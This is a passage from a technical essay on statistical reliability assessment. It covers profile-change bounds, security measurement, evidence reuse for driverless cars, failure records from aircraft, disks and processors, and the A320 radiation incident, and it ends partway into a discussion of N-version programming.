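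Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, and after about 37 seconds the number no longer fitted in the space allotted to it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later because both ran identical software. Their specification required them to shut down after any error. This makes sense when a component breaks, since the backup is probably healthy, but a flaw in the shared design disables both units. The main computer then processed a diagnostic message from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

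Engineers had considered this kind of error and identified seven variables that might become too large to convert. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the failure. Engineers did simulate many complete Ariane 5 flights, but they used software models instead of the two real units.

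In the formula *Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, the condition of high horizontal speed soon after lift-off had a share *p* of 0 on Ariane 4 and 1 on Ariane 5. The probability of failure under that condition, *q*, was 1 all along, but no number of further Ariane 4 flights would have revealed this because the condition didn't occur on them.

### A bound for a changed profile

Operators usually have some experience of the new conditions, though less than they would like. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what reliability claim a failure-free record still supports when the mix of conditions changes. They had nuclear protection systems in mind. Testers of these systems try to test each type of incident in proportion to how often it will occur, but nobody knows precisely how often rare incidents occur.

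Suppose an assessor has sorted the tests into conditions, with *n*ᵢ tests in condition *i*, and the system has passed them all. The probability of this record is the product of (1 − *q*ᵢ)^*n*ᵢ over all conditions. As with the zero-failure bound, the assessor rejects every combination of *q* values that gives this record a probability below *α*, then finds the remaining combination with the highest *Q* under the new shares *p*ᵢ.

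A simplification makes this easy to solve. Since (1 − *q*)ⁿ is never more than e^(−*nq*), every remaining combination satisfies

*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + … + *n*ₘ*q*ₘ ≤ ln(1/*α*).

At 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side is about 3. It works like a budget. Raising *q*ᵢ by a small amount costs *n*ᵢ times that amount and adds *p*ᵢ times that amount to *Q*. The worst case therefore spends the whole budget on the condition with the highest ratio of *p*ᵢ to *n*ᵢ, which is the one with the fewest tests for its future share of demands. This gives

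*Q* ≤ max(*p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) × ln(1/*α*).

If each condition's new share matches its share of the tests, *p*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is 1/*N* in every condition, and the result is the zero-failure bound again. If one condition becomes ten times as common and gets no extra tests, the bound is ten times as high.

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with 3,000 failure-free tests:

| Condition | Failure-free tests | Share of demands when tested | Share after the change |
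|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

Under the tested shares, the 95 percent bound is 3/3,000, or 0.001. After the change, condition 3 has the highest ratio, and the formula gives 0.102/6 × 3, or about 0.051. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because the simplification is poor when *n*ᵢ is small. The exact bound here is

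*p*₃ × (1 − *α*^(1/*n*₃)) = 0.102 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 0.040.

The bound is 40 times higher, although only one demand in ten has moved to a different condition. Under the simple formula, the operator now has the equivalent of about 59 relevant tests. All six tests in condition 3 count, but those in the other conditions count only up to the number that matches the new proportions. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger, which sums a contribution from every condition, gives a bound far below the true one in this example, so an assessor who used it would be too confident.

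A relatively small number of extra tests can restore the bound if testers run them in the condition that becomes more common. With 300 more tests in condition 3, its ratio falls to 0.102/306, or 1/3,000, and the bound returns to 0.001. But testers may not know which condition will become more common. If the extra ten percentage points could fall on any of the five, the worst case is now condition 1, and the bound is 0.178/234 × 3, or about 0.0023. (The paper's table gives 0.0022, but its text gives a 2.3-fold increase, which agrees with the formula.) Adding 300 tests to each of the five conditions, or 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 wherever the ten points fall.

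Bishop and Povyakalo also suggest a minimum number of tests for every condition, however rare. If 50 conditions are so rare that they would hardly appear in a programme of 4,600 tests, giving each at least five tests adds no more than 250. This gives limited protection, because five tests out of 4,600 cover a condition only while it makes up no more than about one demand in 1,000.

### When an opponent chooses the profile

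Bishop and Povyakalo treat the change in profile as something the operator cannot foresee, and do not consider an enemy who causes it. Their expression can be extended to that case. If an adversary forces condition 3 on every demand, *p*₃ is 1, and the 95 percent bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the operator still cannot rule out that the system fails in nearly four out of ten attacks under condition 3. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the only evidence is the six tests run in that condition. The same bound holds for any mixture of the five conditions the opponent might choose, because a mixture's failure rate cannot exceed that of its worst condition. The condition with the next fewest tests, 234, has a bound of only 0.013.

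To keep the bound at 0.001 whatever condition the opponent chooses, assessors need about 3,000 failure-free tests for each condition. That is 15,000 tests for five conditions and three million for 1,000. They still have good reason to use a long list of conditions, because a broad condition such as "jamming" can hide large differences between cases.

If a condition has never been tested, the data are compatible with every value of *q* from 0 to 1. This may be tolerable in ordinary use if the condition is rare, but if an opponent can force it on every demand, the upper limit on *Q* is 1. An adversary has a motive to look for untested conditions like the one Ariane 5 flew into by accident.

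Even 3,000 tests in each condition would not be enough against an adversary who adapts, because the bound assumes that *q*ᵢ stays the same after the tests. The test result is an average over many variations in the condition, such as changes in the strength, direction and timing of a jamming signal. Suppose the system fails on one variation in 100, so *q*ᵢ is 0.01. An adversary who tries variations at random has a 63 percent chance of finding one that causes a failure within 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance within 300. Software that fails on an input will fail on it again, so the adversary can then repeat the attack, or something close to it. This raises *q*ᵢ from 0.01 to nearly 1, even though the system has not changed.

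Successful defences also lose some of their value as evidence because the opponent adapts. A record of surviving 100 gusts counts in a drone's favour because the next gust will be much like the last, but an opponent who fails to jam the drone 100 times learns which methods to abandon and is less likely to use them again. If engineers then repair a weakness that the opponent has found, tests against the old method are relevant only as long as the opponent keeps using it.

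### Measuring security like reliability

Computer scientists faced this problem when they tried to quantify security. In 1993, evaluators usually rated a computer system's security by the safeguards in its design, as the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" did, but a high rating did not show how often attackers would get in. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether security could instead be measured by something like a failure rate.

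They treated a security breach as the counterpart of a failure, and a vulnerability as the counterpart of a fault. Time had no obvious counterpart, since a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They proposed to use the attacker's effort, which combines money, hours, skill and anything else the attacker spends. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, then

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

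is the probability that the system withstands an effort of *e*. If breaches occurred at a constant rate per unit of effort, *R*(*e*) would be e^(−*λe*), and an owner could estimate the breach rate *λ* in much the same way as a failure rate.

Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the chance of a breach could fall or rise as an attacker spends more effort. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, so each further unit of effort should achieve less. But they also learn from failed attempts, which should make later ones more effective. One of their examples is an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats a guess. With 10,000 possible passwords, the chance that the next guess succeeds rises from one in 10,000 at the start to one in 1,000 after 9,000 wrong guesses. An owner who counted those 9,000 guesses as independent tests would calculate a 95 percent upper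 bound of one in 3,000, a third of the true chance.

The two tendencies might cancel out. An owner who faces a long series of attackers, each making a small effort, might also see breaches at a fairly steady rate. Littlewood and colleagues left these questions to experiment. They concluded that security would never have a fixed operational profile, because attackers give up on methods that fail and invent new ones. But they doubted that this was decisive, because to a system's owner an inventive attacker is much like nature, which also produces inputs the owner had not thought of.

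*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment by some of the same researchers. In a later experiment, reported in *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers recorded what they did. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases, in which attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally invent new ones. During the standard phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as expected if breaches occur at a constant rate, so Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that traditional reliability methods might apply.

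This supports the analogy, but only for the phase in which attackers use known methods. Jonsson and Olovsson expected few successes in the innovative phase, which matters most for a well-defended system. A military opponent with months to study a captured drone can also get much further in that phase than a student volunteer.

Other researchers rejected the analogy for deliberate attacks. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche accept models based on independent random events for hardware faults and, as an approximation, for most software design faults, but not for attacks. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most methods for quantifying security was still unclear.

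Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, argues that even a mathematical proof cannot settle whether a real system is secure, partly because nobody can list in advance every property a secure system must have. Böhme's example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, including a proof that it keeps data confidential. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed how to infer secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to run a program, which the proof had not covered because nobody had known it needed to.

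Böhme concludes that engineers should assume every sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. He recommends that they repeatedly find a flaw, repair it, and correct the method that should have caught it. This can make a system much harder to attack, but it does not produce a failure probability.

A breach rate can still be useful if it refers to a stated group of attackers with stated resources. A company that sees thousands of similar attacks a month can estimate how many will succeed next month, much as a drone operator can make estimates about gusts. That estimate does not apply to an opponent who studies one system for a year and attacks it once in a new way, because there are no similar attacks to count.

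### Moving evidence to a new domain

An operator that takes driverless cars into a new season or city has to decide how much to rely on their old record. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), assessors often either reuse all of it, which can make them overconfident, or discard it, which wastes costly evidence. The paper instead applies conservative Bayesian inference to two domains at once.

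Their example is a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer, with the same software. They count driving in scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. The assessor does not know the failure probability per scenario in either season, but states two beliefs about them:

- In each season, the failure probability is at or below a small value *ε*, with confidence *θ*.
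- The failure probability in summer is no worse than in winter, with confidence *φ*.

The theorem extends the search for the least favourable prior to both failure probabilities together. The result is the lowest confidence that the summer failure probability meets its target, given both failure-free records. The "no worse than" belief is needed to link the two seasons, because without it good performance in winter could occur with any performance in summer.

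In the numerical example, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and the target for summer is one in 1,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set *φ* at 90 percent because adverse scenarios make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a confidence of 84.4 percent with no winter record, and about 89.9 percent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because confidence levels off at a value that depends on the assessor's stated beliefs.

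These percentages are higher than the stated beliefs seem to justify. With no winter record, the previous section's single-domain formula gives 82.7 percent from the same inputs. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that fits the stated beliefs gives about 85 percent. That prior assigns a 10 percent chance to the car never failing in winter but just missing the target in summer. The paper omits the theorem's proof, so the cause of the difference is unclear, and the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 is best treated as a rough illustration.

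The rate is low because the assessor relies on one general belief about the seasons. An assessor willing to assume more could reuse much more of the record. If "adverse" and "ordinary" were the only two conditions that mattered, and the car's failure probability in each were the same all year, 1,000 winter scenarios would count as about 945 summer ones under Bishop and Povyakalo's formula. This assumes that winter rain is as difficult as whatever is classed as adverse in summer, such as low sun or heavier traffic.

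The "no worse than" assumption is much harder to defend when conditions get worse. For a car that has driven only in summer and is about to enter its first winter, the weather statistics that justified a *φ* of 90 percent become evidence against the assumption. With a low *φ*, the least favourable prior can combine excellent performance in summer with poor performance in winter, so a clean summer record no longer supports a claim about winter. Reweighting by condition still works if the operator knows how often each condition will occur. Under the same two-condition assumption, 1,000 summer scenarios would count as about 640 in winter.

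An adversary makes the assumption even harder to justify. An assessor can compare last year's weather with forecasts for the coming season, but has no equivalent statistics for an adversary's plans. The adversary is also trying to make conditions worse. An assessor who claims 90 percent confidence that next month's jamming will be no worse than last month's needs a reason to think the adversary can't improve.

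The method also requires the car to stay the same. A software update between seasons would add a second change on top of the change in conditions, a case Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. Several safety standards already accept arguments that a new or modified system is no worse than an existing one, including "proven in use" arguments for parts of road vehicles. These standards do not specify how much weight to give such a judgement once new evidence comes in.

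### When records omit the details

All these calculations depend on what the operator recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine records that show when a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a safety monitor in a driverless car, which checks each planned movement and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by missing a real danger (a false negative).

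Salako and Muhammad show that conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior, makes up for detail missing from a log only while the record is free of failures. In their example, the assessor begins with 90 percent confidence that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in nine billion. After a long run without failure, confidence reaches the required 95 percent. The monitor then fails once, and the assessor must work out how many more failure-free decisions would bring confidence back to 95 percent.

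If the first run lasted about 900 billion decisions, the answers are as follows:

| What the assessor knows | Further failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | About 9 billion |
| The type of failure, and that neither type can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, but with a minimum only for the two probabilities combined | No number is enough |

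Knowing the type of failure makes the assessor more cautious, by a factor of about 1,000 or without limit. Suppose the monitor missed a danger. The assessor believed that the monitor was probably good, but had not specified which kind of error a good monitor makes. A good monitor might produce almost only false alarms and almost never miss a danger, so under this prior the failure is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log does not record the type, the failure could have been a false alarm, and it is much weaker evidence that the monitor is bad.

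For any prior, the confidence calculated from the incomplete log is a weighted average of the confidences for each type of failure that might have occurred. This average cannot be lower than the lowest of them, so the calculation can be too optimistic even with the least favourable prior. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of types that fits the log and using the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, the possible combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

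The infinite requirement in the last row comes from an extreme prior in which a good monitor never makes one of the two errors. The requirement becomes finite if there is evidence that each kind of error has some minimum probability. Such evidence exists for many image classifiers, since even the best ones in published comparisons still make both. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and do not convert the monitor's errors into crashes. The dangerous optimism is still plausible in practice, because a company is likely to keep driving after one failure and then argue that the record since then has restored confidence.

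Recording the type can be difficult. Analysts can check what happened after the monitor allowed a movement, but if it made the car brake, they can't see what would have happened otherwise. A safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct the alternative from sensor data, including how other road users might have reacted. In a US trial of connected-vehicle warning systems in 2012 and 2013, the vehicles recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video, so analysts could separate valid alerts from false and missed ones.

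A missing condition matters even when the record shows no failures, unlike a missing failure type, which matters only after a failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Popov, also from 2026, of two ways to assess driverless cars. One tracked the car's operating modes, and the other pooled them and used conservative Bayesian inference. The pooled assessment was not always the more cautious.

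The changed-profile bound shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an operator has logged 3,000 drone trips without a failure and expects gusts on 10.2 percent of trips next season. If 306 of the logged trips were gusty, the operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the drone will fail on no more than one trip in 1,000. If six were gusty, the limit is about 40 in 1,000, and if none were, it is more than 100 in 1,000. If the log doesn't record wind, the operator can't tell which limit applies.

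## Failure records from aircraft, disks and computers

The calculations so far assume that failure rates stay constant, that failures are independent, and that every failure is logged. Airlines and data centres have recorded failures for decades, on far more equipment than any driverless fleet owns, so their records are a good check on these assumptions.

### Aircraft parts and the bathtub curve

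Engineers once believed that all equipment becomes less reliable after a certain age, which would justify overhauling every part before then. United Airlines tested this belief against its own records while lengthening the intervals between overhauls. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report the airline produced for the US Defense Department, describes the results.

Their most useful measure was the conditional probability of failure, the chance that a part which has reached a given age will fail in the next interval. United had data on 58,432 operating hours of the Boeing 737 engine between May and July 1974. An engine fresh from the workshop had a 69.2 percent chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure and a 63.9 percent chance of running for 1,200. So 5.3 percent of all engines fail between those ages, and dividing this by the 69.2 percent still running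 at 1,000 hours gives a conditional probability of 7.7 percent.

United's curves of failure probability against age fell into six patterns, instead of the single bathtub-shaped curve that was expected. A bathtub curve starts high because some new parts are defective, drops to a low and constant level, and climbs again as parts wear out. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* lists the share of each pattern but calls these shares of failures, when Nowlan and Heap counted types of item.

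| Pattern | Share of items | Chance of failure as the item ages |
|---|---|---|
| A (bathtub) | 4% | High, then low and constant, then a clear wear-out period |
| B | 2% | Constant or slowly rising, then a clear wear-out period |
| C | 5% | Slowly rising, with no distinct wear-out age |
| D | 7% | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level |
| E | 14% | Constant |
| F | 68% | High when new, then constant or very slowly rising |

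Only 6 percent of the items had a clear wear-out period. Most of these were simple parts, such as tyres and brake pads. A complex item such as an engine can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over a wide range of ages. Of 50 newly installed engines, 21 failed within 2,000 hours. Their average age at failure was 861 hours, but the failures did not cluster around that age. The mean time between failures for the same 50 engines was 3,622 hours.

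Overhauling the 737 engines every 2,000 hours would have reduced failures from 552 to 416 per million hours, but it would have increased the number of engines sent to the workshop from 552 to 718. Scheduled overhaul increased the failure rate of many complex items because it returned stable machines to the risky period after assembly.

The exact percentages apply to one airline's equipment. *The Six Failure Patterns*, a trade guide from Reliable, cites a NASA summary that dates United's data to 1968 and compares them with a Swedish study from 1973 and a US Navy study from 1982. Across the three, 77 to 92 percent of failures were unrelated to age.

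This supports using a constant failure rate, but a rate that does not change with age can still change with conditions. Nowlan and Heap say a part fails when the stress on it exceeds its resistance. The joints between an aircraft's wings and fuselage withstand normal turbulence for a very long time, but perhaps not a tornado. An engine's fan blades can run for thousands of hours and then break when they hit a goose. The flat part of each curve therefore reflects how often United's aircraft met such peaks in stress.

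### Disk drives and their datasheets

Disk manufacturers state reliability as a mean time to failure, often a million hours. At that rate, about 0.88 percent of disks that run continuously (8,760 hours a year) should fail each year. Schroeder and Gibson (2007), in *Disk failures in the real world*, compared such figures with seven sets of replacement records for about 100,000 disks from at least four manufacturers. The disks were in supercomputers and at internet companies, and each set of records covered between one month and five years.

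The datasheets implied annual failure rates of 0.58 to 0.88 percent, but customers replaced an average of 3 percent of disks less than five years old each year. Rates for different groups of disks ranged from 0.5 to 13.5 percent. Network Computing's *The Truth About Storage Reliability* reports that a Google study presented at the same conference found a similar gap.

Customers and manufacturers may disagree about what counts as a failure. One manufacturer found nothing wrong with 43 percent of the disks that customers returned. But even if 43 percent of replacements were unnecessary, most of the rates would still be more than double the datasheet figure. Schroeder and Gibson also found that supposedly superior disks needed replacing about as often as cheaper ones. They suggest that temperature, workload and handling may matter more than differences between the disks.

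The records also contradict the assumption of a constant failure rate. In one supercomputer, disk replacements rose every year, and by the fourth and fifth years they were seven to ten times what the datasheet implied. Its file servers had needed no new disks in their first 12 months. They held 1,088 disks of one model, so the zero-failure bound would have put that model's failure rate below 0.28 percent a year with 95 percent confidence. Over the whole five years, the operators of the same machine replaced an average of 2.2 percent a year, eight times that limit. The bound failed because it does not allow for ageing.

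The failures were also not independent. Nearly a fifth of all months had 20 or more replacements, whereas independent failures at a constant rate would have produced that many in fewer than one month in 400. Ageing explains some of the clustering, but even within a single year, weeks with many replacements tended to follow one another. Disks in one room share the same temperature, for example, so a cooling problem raises the risk for all of them. Anyone who relies on a second disk to survive while the first is replaced needs to allow for this clustering.

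### Testing parts at high temperature

A million hours is 114 years, so no manufacturer has observed a disk for that long. Schroeder and Gibson explain that manufacturers usually estimate a new product's failure rate from earlier products or from accelerated life tests, which put parts under extra stress so they fail sooner.

The most common stress is heat, which speeds up many of the chemical and physical processes that damage electronics. If one such process causes the failures, the Arrhenius formula gives the factor by which a hot test accelerates it:

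*A* = exp[(*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)].

*T*₁ is the temperature in use and *T*₂ is the temperature in the test, both in kelvins. *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *E*, the activation energy, describes how strongly the process depends on temperature. Engineers can estimate it by testing at several temperatures.

Take a chip that runs at 55 °C (328.15 K) in a vehicle and at 125 °C (398.15 K) in the test, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts:

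*A* = exp[(0.7/0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)] ≈ 78.

Each hour in the oven counts as 78 hours in the vehicle, so a test of 1,000 hours, about six weeks, is equivalent to nearly nine years. If 1,000 chips pass without a failure, their combined test time is equivalent to 78 million hours in the vehicle. The 3/*N* rule then gives a mean time to failure of at least 26 million hours, with 95 percent confidence.

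The result is very sensitive to the activation energy *E*. Lowering *E* from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the factor from 78 to 42 and the claim by almost half. The 95 percent confidence does not cover errors in *E*.

A bigger problem arises when failures in use come from a different mechanism. Suppose the chip also degrades through a second process with an activation energy of 0.3 eV. The same oven accelerates that process only 6.5 times, so the test covers about nine months of it. A chip could pass easily and then fail in its second year. The oven can also cause failures that would never happen in the vehicle, for example by softening a plastic. An oven test is little use for predicting damage from vibration, which needs a separate test.

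Handbook predictions require no testing. Engineers look up a failure rate for each type of part, adjust it for temperature and environment, and add up the results. In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a panel of the US National Research Council criticised the best-known source of such rates, the military handbook MIL-HDBK-217. The handbook assumes constant failure rates and does not model how parts fail, and its data are decades old. The panel favoured predictions based on the physics of each failure mechanism. Engineers can recalculate these for a hotter or rougher environment if they have identified the right mechanism.

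### Rare faults in software

Edward Adams's 1984 IBM study described faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. No single customer could have measured such a low rate, but if 10,000 customers run the same program, one such fault causes about two failures a year among them. Large fleets are valuable because they reveal faults that one machine would almost never trigger.

Adams asked whether customers should install every available repair in advance or wait until a fault affected them. Repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Removing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.0002 failures a year. A hypothetical repair for that fault, with a 1 percent chance of adding one that causes a failure every ten years, would add an average of 0.001 failures a year, five times as many as it prevents. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a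 small number of faults that caused frequent failures, which customers discovered early. Once a program had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off waiting.

Other faults are hard to find because they depend on more than the input. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified faults in the flight software of 18 missions run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. They called a fault a "Bohrbug" if testers can easily isolate and remove it. A "Mandelbug" seems to behave chaotically, and the program may work if it tries again. For example, two parts of a program may write to the same place in memory and cause a failure only if they do so in an unusual order. Some Mandelbugs are related to ageing and cause trouble only after the program has been running for a long time, as the Patriot's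 clock error did.

Littlewood's point that a program which fails on an input will fail on it every time applies to Mandelbugs only if "input" includes the exact timing of events and everything in the computer's memory. Testers can rarely reproduce all of that. Degraded conditions can change the timing. When a drone's radio link slows down, messages arrive late or in a different order, and a fault that was almost harmless on a good link may start to cause failures.

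Restarting is often a sensible remedy, and on a spacecraft it may be much safer than installing new code. But a successful restart removes the evidence, so a log of only confirmed defects or replaced parts will omit the failure.

### Processors that silently give wrong answers

A failing computer usually crashes or reports an error, but in silent data corruption the hardware produces a wrong result and the program continues. Engineers have known for decades that radiation can cause this by randomly changing a stored bit. Facebook began to investigate other causes in its data centres in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that some of the company's processors made repeatable calculation errors because of their own characteristics.

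Field data had already changed engineers' view of computer memory. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of research computing, describes a 2009 study in which more than 8 percent of memory modules had errors each year. This rate was much higher than earlier assumptions implied, and permanent defects caused more of the errors than random disturbances did.

A computer can detect a random bit flip by repeating the calculation, because a flip is unlikely to strike the same calculation twice. This safety check can miss a permanent processor defect, which may produce the same wrong answer both times. Errors from a defective processor also cluster in one machine, which again violates the assumption of independence.

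Google's Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that factory tests miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry targets, for every type of computing chip in data centres. They call for ways to detect defective chips in service and to diagnose them quickly from the system's incorrect behaviour. The estimate may not hold for the computers in cars or missiles, whose makers may test them differently. But the operator of a few hundred drones has much less chance of noticing that one of them is calculating wrongly than a data-centre operator, who can compare results across huge numbers of machines.

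The problem persisted in 2026, when *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* cited reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba of silent errors in both ordinary processors and AI accelerators, despite extensive validation. Error-correcting codes protect memory well, but not arithmetic. Programmers can add checksums to matrix calculations, which make up most of the work in a neural network. They append the column totals to a matrix before multiplying it, then check that the totals still agree. *ITHICA* (2026) proposes checks on individual instructions within a running program.

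### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected this after four or five seconds. The drop probably happened as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigation agency. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports 22 minor injuries.

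AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's maintenance entry, which looks routine. Mechanics replaced one computer, the system passed its test, and they noted no further faults. A statistician would count that entry as one failed unit.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls on a significant number of aircraft. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, put the number at about 6,000. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. It ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. For about two-thirds of the aircraft, airlines only had to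 reinstall an earlier version of the software, according to Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025).

Aircraft designers have long known that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer. Daniels, who has worked on Airbus software, says they usually protect against this with redundancy. For example, three channels might perform the same calculation and vote, so that two sound channels outvote a corrupted one. Airbus traced the weakness to bit flips to a recent software release, L104. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function which the other channels did not check. A software change could therefore make a harmless bit flip dangerous without any change in the radiation or the basic hardware. As with Waymo's school-bus release, the previous version's safe record did not carry over to the new one.

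The cause remains uncertain. The US investigation was still open in May 2026. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. No solar particle storm was in progress on 30 October, so the centre considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than a particle from the Sun.

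The cause makes a large difference to any prediction, because solar storms are rare, whereas cosmic rays strike aircraft on every flight. If a cosmic ray was responsible, the A320 failed in ordinary conditions, and nobody yet knows how L104 behaves in severe ones.

A radiation storm arrived on 11 November, while airlines were still using L104. At cruising altitude, radiation rose to nearly ten times its normal level. Suppose that normal radiation causes one upset a year across the whole fleet, and that the storm lasted ten hours. (Both numbers are invented.) At ten times the usual rate, the storm would cause about 0.01 upsets on average. A storm with no upsets would therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only increases in the upset rate of more than about 2,600-fold. According to SIDC, the largest radiation storm on record, in 1956, was far stronger, and much more extreme events occur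 once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

### What the records leave out

Replacement logs miss failures that people fix without replacing a part. In the supercomputer with the ageing disks, processors and memory accounted for 41 percent of the parts replaced but 73 percent of the hardware problems that took a machine out of service. Many of those problems disappeared after a reboot. The failure count at another site also excludes 11,000 disks that the customer replaced in October 2006 because a lubricant had broken down and caused frequent errors.

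Silent failures are even harder to account for because they look like successes. If an operator notices only a fraction *d* of all failures, the 95 percent bound after *N* demands with no recorded failure is about 3/(*dN*) instead of 3/*N*. For example, if a drone operator notices one failure in ten, the bound after 3,000 trips with no recorded failure is one failure in 100 trips, ten times higher than if the operator noticed every failure. If nobody knows *d*, the log cannot provide a bound.

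Errors in exposure can be just as large. One internet company in Schroeder and Gibson's study grew from 420 servers to 9,232 during data collection. Its log contains 506 disk events in 20 months, and it had 39,039 disks at the end. Dividing the events by the final number of disks gives about 0.8 percent a year, almost exactly the datasheet rate. When Schroeder and Gibson used purchase records to work out how many disks were running at each time, and added replacements that staff had made but not logged, the rate rose to 3.1 percent.

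Counting harmless errors would also be useful. Daniels helped to write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of critical values, repaired any copy that became corrupted, and recorded how often this happened. He suspects that such corruption is quite common. Counts from many aircraft would show how the rate changes with altitude and solar activity before anyone is hurt. The Israeli recordings could likewise have revealed the Patriot's problem before it caused harm.

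Maintenance also affects the data. If an airline removes every engine after 1,000 hours, its records contain no engine that has run for 1,500, and statistics cannot recover what would have happened had the engines stayed in service. Airlines also discard some parts early because a failure would be catastrophic. Their records contain few such failures because the maintenance works, so they give little idea of what would happen if a war or a shortage of spares kept those parts in service longer.

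None of these records comes from equipment under attack, and even for natural hazards, a larger fleet does not always provide more evidence. A fleet of 10,000 drones that flies over one city for a year accumulates 10,000 drone-years of wear but is exposed to only one year of the city's weather. If a severe ice storm hits that city in one year out of ten, there is a 90 percent chance that the record contains none, regardless of fleet size.

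## Laboratory experiments on redundancy, bad weather and sensor attacks

Researchers can use experiments to study conditions that may be missing from a fleet's records, such as an ice storm. They can blur a camera's view, remove most of a laser sensor's readings or alter a road sign, and then count the errors. They can also test redundancy, the usual defence against failures that nobody predicted.

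Redundancy works well against broken components, but not against a fault that every copy shares, such as the one that shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority answer.

### Programs that fail together

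On paper, the gain is enormous. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, take three programs that each give a wrong answer on one input in a million. The system fails only if at least two of them are wrong on the same input. Three different pairs could do this, so if the programs fail independently, the probability per input is about

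3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹².

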